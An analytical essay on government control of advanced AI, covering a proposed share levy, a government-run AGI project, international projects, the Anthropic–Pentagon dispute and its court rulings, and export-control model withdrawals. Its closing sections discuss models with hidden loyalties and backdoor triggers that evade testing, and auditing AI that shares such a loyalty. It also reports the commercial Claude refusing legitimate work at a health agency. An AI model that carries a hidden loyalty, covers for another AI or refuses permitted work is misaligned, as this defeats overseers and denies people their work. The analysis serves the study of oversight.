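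Some American politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy that the companies would pay in shares, arguing that their models were trained on everyone's culture (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). That month Trump also spoke of AI companies "giving back something to the public". Half of Anthropic would have been worth roughly $800 billion at its first closing price, or about $2,400 for each person in the United States. Norway's oil fund, by comparison, holds more than $390,000 per citizen.

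Economists have warned that a government with a budget deficit would have to borrow to buy shares. A levy would avoid the borrowing, though at the expense of existing shareholders. Zuckerman's other worry, that a fund might protect AI companies from regulation and competition, applies whether the government buys shares or uses a levy. If the government owned half of Anthropic, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by 5% would cost the public fund about $40 billion. Officials might hesitate to impose the rule, or favour Anthropic over a new competitor.

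The government's control would depend on the terms of its shares. When it took about 10% of Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. At US Steel it has a "golden share", which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. With a golden share in an AI lab, the government could stop the lab from selling its weights to a foreign government. If the share also covered new models, a president could block one he considered politically hostile.

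In a government-run AGI project, officials would direct the research, hold the model weights and control post-training. No democracy is known to have such a project, but some people think the United States should start one.

### The case for a government-led project

Aschenbrenner predicted in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the American government would help run AGI development by 2027 or 2028. The labs might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily, but he did not expect it to seize them. He thought that AI far more capable than people would determine military power, and that a start-up could not protect such AI from Chinese spies and should not decide alone how to use it. He trusted an elected president, Congress, the courts and a military chain of command more than a chief executive's good intentions.

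The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in November 2024. Its first recommendation was a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating. The government would become a very large customer and funder, but officials would not necessarily run the research.

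A government might also pay for safety work that companies neglect. Suppose six months of extra testing would cost a lab $10 billion in lost sales and avert an expected $100 billion of harm. If the lab would bear only 5% of that harm, testing would save it $5 billion, which is less than the lost sales. A government that cared about everyone affected would want the test, but it could order or pay for the test without running the lab. This is therefore a better argument for regulation and grants than for a public project.

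The argument from security is stronger, because a government can vet staff, guard buildings and use secret intelligence about foreign hackers. But Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, points out that one project would probably be harder to steal from but would attract more serious attacks. The government could also help several companies improve their security.

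Merging the labs would largely end the race between American companies, but its effect on the race with China is less clear. If the United States pooled its chips, it might gain a large enough lead to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and it might be hard to pause a project that politicians had founded to win a race. Bureaucracy could also slow the work, which the Commission would consider a drawback but someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome.

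### The case against putting everything in one project

Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. Today, rival labs have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's faults. They also have to sell their best models to stay competitive, which gives other people access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best models for itself and the officials who supervised it. It would probably also work very closely with the president, leaving fewer independent people who could object.

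The government could add safeguards, such as letting companies sell versions of the project's models. But officials could withdraw that permission, whereas competition forces companies to sell their own models. Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful enough. Secrecy makes such abuse harder to prevent, because voters cannot punish a government for something they don't know about. The legitimacy Aschenbrenner hoped for depends on people outside the project knowing enough to object.

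The best number of projects depends partly on whether uncontrollable AI or AI secretly loyal to one person is the greater danger. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of building a system that its developers cannot control, and that one such system would cause a catastrophe. The risk is 5% with one project, but about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five independent projects. Suppose instead that each has a 5% chance of building AI with a hidden loyalty to one person, but that any honest project could expose or resist the others. The risk is again 5% with one project, but with five independent projects it falls to 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, because all five would have to be corrupt.

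Real projects are not independent, since they hire the same people, copy each other's methods and may answer to the same president. The calculation still shows why people who mainly fear accidents tend to want fewer projects, while those who mainly fear a seizure of power tend to want more. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain.

### Projects run by several governments

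If no single government can be trusted with AGI, several might develop it together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which the group describes as work in progress, examines this idea and considers projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or a coalition. One paper in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

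One possible model for a joint AGI project is Intelsat, which the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members paid and voted roughly in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States about 61% of the votes at first. The United States might accept a similar arrangement for AGI because it would still lead the project. Its partners' influence would depend on the voting rules. With 61% of the votes, the United States could pass any decision that needed a simple majority alone, but it would need allies if important decisions required two thirds.

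Such allies could refuse to approve a dangerous use of the system if one member's democracy weakened. But if the chips and weights were all in the United States, an American president could seize them regardless of the treaty or the other members' votes. The members could reduce this risk by putting data centres in several countries and requiring keys from more than one government to decrypt the weights, though a host might still force local staff to help.

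They would also have to decide whether to admit authoritarian states. Including China could reduce the pressure to race, but it would give the Chinese government a share of the technology and a say over it. A coalition of democracies would avoid that, but China might build a rival system faster.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without human control. Anthropic relied on the contract alone to enforce these limits because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern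 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei explained that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws.

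Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

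Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. No other American company has received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours and accepted the phrase "any lawful use", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*. OpenAI said the deal made clear that domestic surveillance would be illegal. Critics replied that the government has often considered it legal to buy and analyse commercial data about Americans in bulk. OpenAI later admitted that the deal looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further limits on intelligence agencies. Anthropic's refusal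 therefore did not keep advanced AI from the Pentagon, but the controversy may have helped improve OpenAI's terms.

The government's conduct raised doubts about how dangerous it thought Anthropic was. In the memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company "hostile" and warned that it might disable Claude during a war. Two days after the memo's date, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model.

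### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington ruled against it, two to one, on 25 September.

| Question | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did it apply? | A procurement law on risks to national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
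| Did Claude present a supply-chain risk under that law? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What was the result? | Cancelled one designation and the wider bans | Upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |

Lin found that the government's only justification was Michael's four-page memo. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon had already installed. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" and ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free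 speech and due process.

The appeals court gave the government far more latitude. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority cited cases in which Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had examined one such problem, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

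The judges in Washington were also reluctant to interfere during a war. In April they had refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). If courts defer most during emergencies, their protection may be weakest when a government has the most reason to expand its powers.

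On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association, has also criticised the ruling for widening what counts as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still pending in November, as was the government's appeal in California.

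The dispute gives the third premise moderate support. Anthropic published its reasons, sued, obtained the government's internal memo and won in one court, which an Emirati company that defied its government could not expect to do. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did 149 former judges. But the penalties began at once, while Lin's first order blocking them came 27 days later and her final ruling took six months. The institutions also did more to protect the company's right to object than to settle whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which neither court had to decide.

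### Whether a supplier may limit lawful use

The government argues that elected leaders should decide, within the law, how to defend the country. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then cannot be certain what they may do.

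This is a serious argument for rejecting Anthropic's terms and buying from someone else. A general should not have to phone a software company in the middle of a battle, which Michael claimed Anthropic had proposed for exceptions to its two limits. Most people would also object if an aircraft maker tried to choose which wars its aeroplanes could fight in. But the argument does not justify Hegseth's announcement, which forbade every military contractor to do unrelated business with the company.

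The word "lawful" also offers less protection than it seems. Government lawyers often interpret surveillance law in secret, and Congress wrote much of it when no agency had enough staff to read millions of people's messages. So a practice can be legal mainly because nobody expected it to become possible. The best remedy is for legislators to set the limits. Until they do, a supplier's contract may contain the only rule that specifically addresses the new practice.

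Relying on that is uncomfortable because private companies are not democratic either, and a lab that answered to neither the government nor the public could itself become dangerous. American voters did not choose Anthropic's two prohibitions and cannot vote to keep them. The company's founders control most shareholder decisions. A company's internal checks can also fail under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

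### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government can also control labs it neither owns nor funds. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Lawfare reported in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

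An executive order that month had called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concluded that the government was running a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement.

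Governments have good reasons to examine a powerful model before anyone can buy it. If the model could help people attack hospitals or power stations, waiting for a court case could be disastrous. But without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer. Officials can therefore exert political control over AGI development even when it is private. Clear legislation would restrain them better and help companies show when a demand was improper.

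### What follows if a democracy weakens

A company that accepts a democratic sponsor also takes a risk on that country's future governments. The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by roughly a quarter, from about 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025. V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, a category that requires the kind of checks the third premise depends on.

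The United States still scores far above the UAE's 0.08, and one bad year does not predict the next. But an AI system could outlast several governments. A democracy with a 1% chance each year of losing its effective checks would have about an 18% chance of losing them within 20 years. A company that considered only the present government would miss most of that risk.

The danger depends on what the next ruler would inherit. A government-run project would give him the weights, the chips and control over post-training on his first day. If the state held voting shares, he might have to replace directors first, which would take longer and attract attention. If it had only paid for research or computers, he could threaten to cut the funding, but he would still need the developers' cooperation or a new law. A democracy that wants the public to share in AI profits could reduce the danger by taking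 non-voting shares.

Private ownership would slow such a ruler but might not stop him. The dispute with Anthropic shows that a president can put great pressure on a lab he does not own, and the June order shows that he can have its models withdrawn. Still, a private lab can make its refusal public and force him to act openly. Officials inside a secret project could resign or leak documents, but they would risk prison for leaking classified information.

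### Safeguards and how they could fail

Congress can refuse to pay for a project, demand reports and change the law. In July 2026 a defence bill included a ban on designating American companies as supply-chain risks merely for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Such oversight can fail if legislators support the president out of loyalty or do not know what he is doing. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in military spending, agreed to stop asking about a secret Manhattan Project plant. He learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in 1945. A law requiring reports to a committee with its own technical staff would help, as long as officials told the committee the truth.

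Having several developers can prevent one project from controlling everything. But competition lets a government punish a developer that refuses its terms and buy from another, as the Pentagon did. A law that set the same minimum limits for every supplier would remove much of the government's leverage. Separate systems can also make it unclear who is responsible for abuse. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented surveillance systems spread responsibility among many organisations, while centralised systems in security agencies often escape formal oversight. Several developers therefore protect the public best when each has a clear duty to report abuse and an independent body can inspect them all.

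Developers could train models to refuse unlawful orders, which might replace some of the protection that disobedient soldiers once provided. But models judge legality poorly when users hide a task's purpose or split the task into harmless-looking steps. They may also refuse legitimate work, as the commercial Claude did at the public health agency. And whoever controls post-training can remove the refusals. This safeguard would be much stronger if no single official could change the model and the armed forces could install only versions that outside experts had approved.

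Those experts would also need to look for hidden loyalties, which ordinary testing would probably miss. If the trigger for the disloyal behaviour occurred in one prompt in a million, 100,000 random prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including it, and a plotter could choose a phrase that no tester would try. Auditors would therefore need the weights, the training data and records of who had changed them. Even then, they might miss a hidden loyalty if they checked using AI from the same developer, because that AI could have the same loyalty.

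An auditor the president can fire may also be afraid to report what he finds. Congress could give auditors fixed terms and require them to report to both parties and to a court. That would make it harder for one person to hide a corrupted model, but it would protect the public only if someone had the power to switch the model off.
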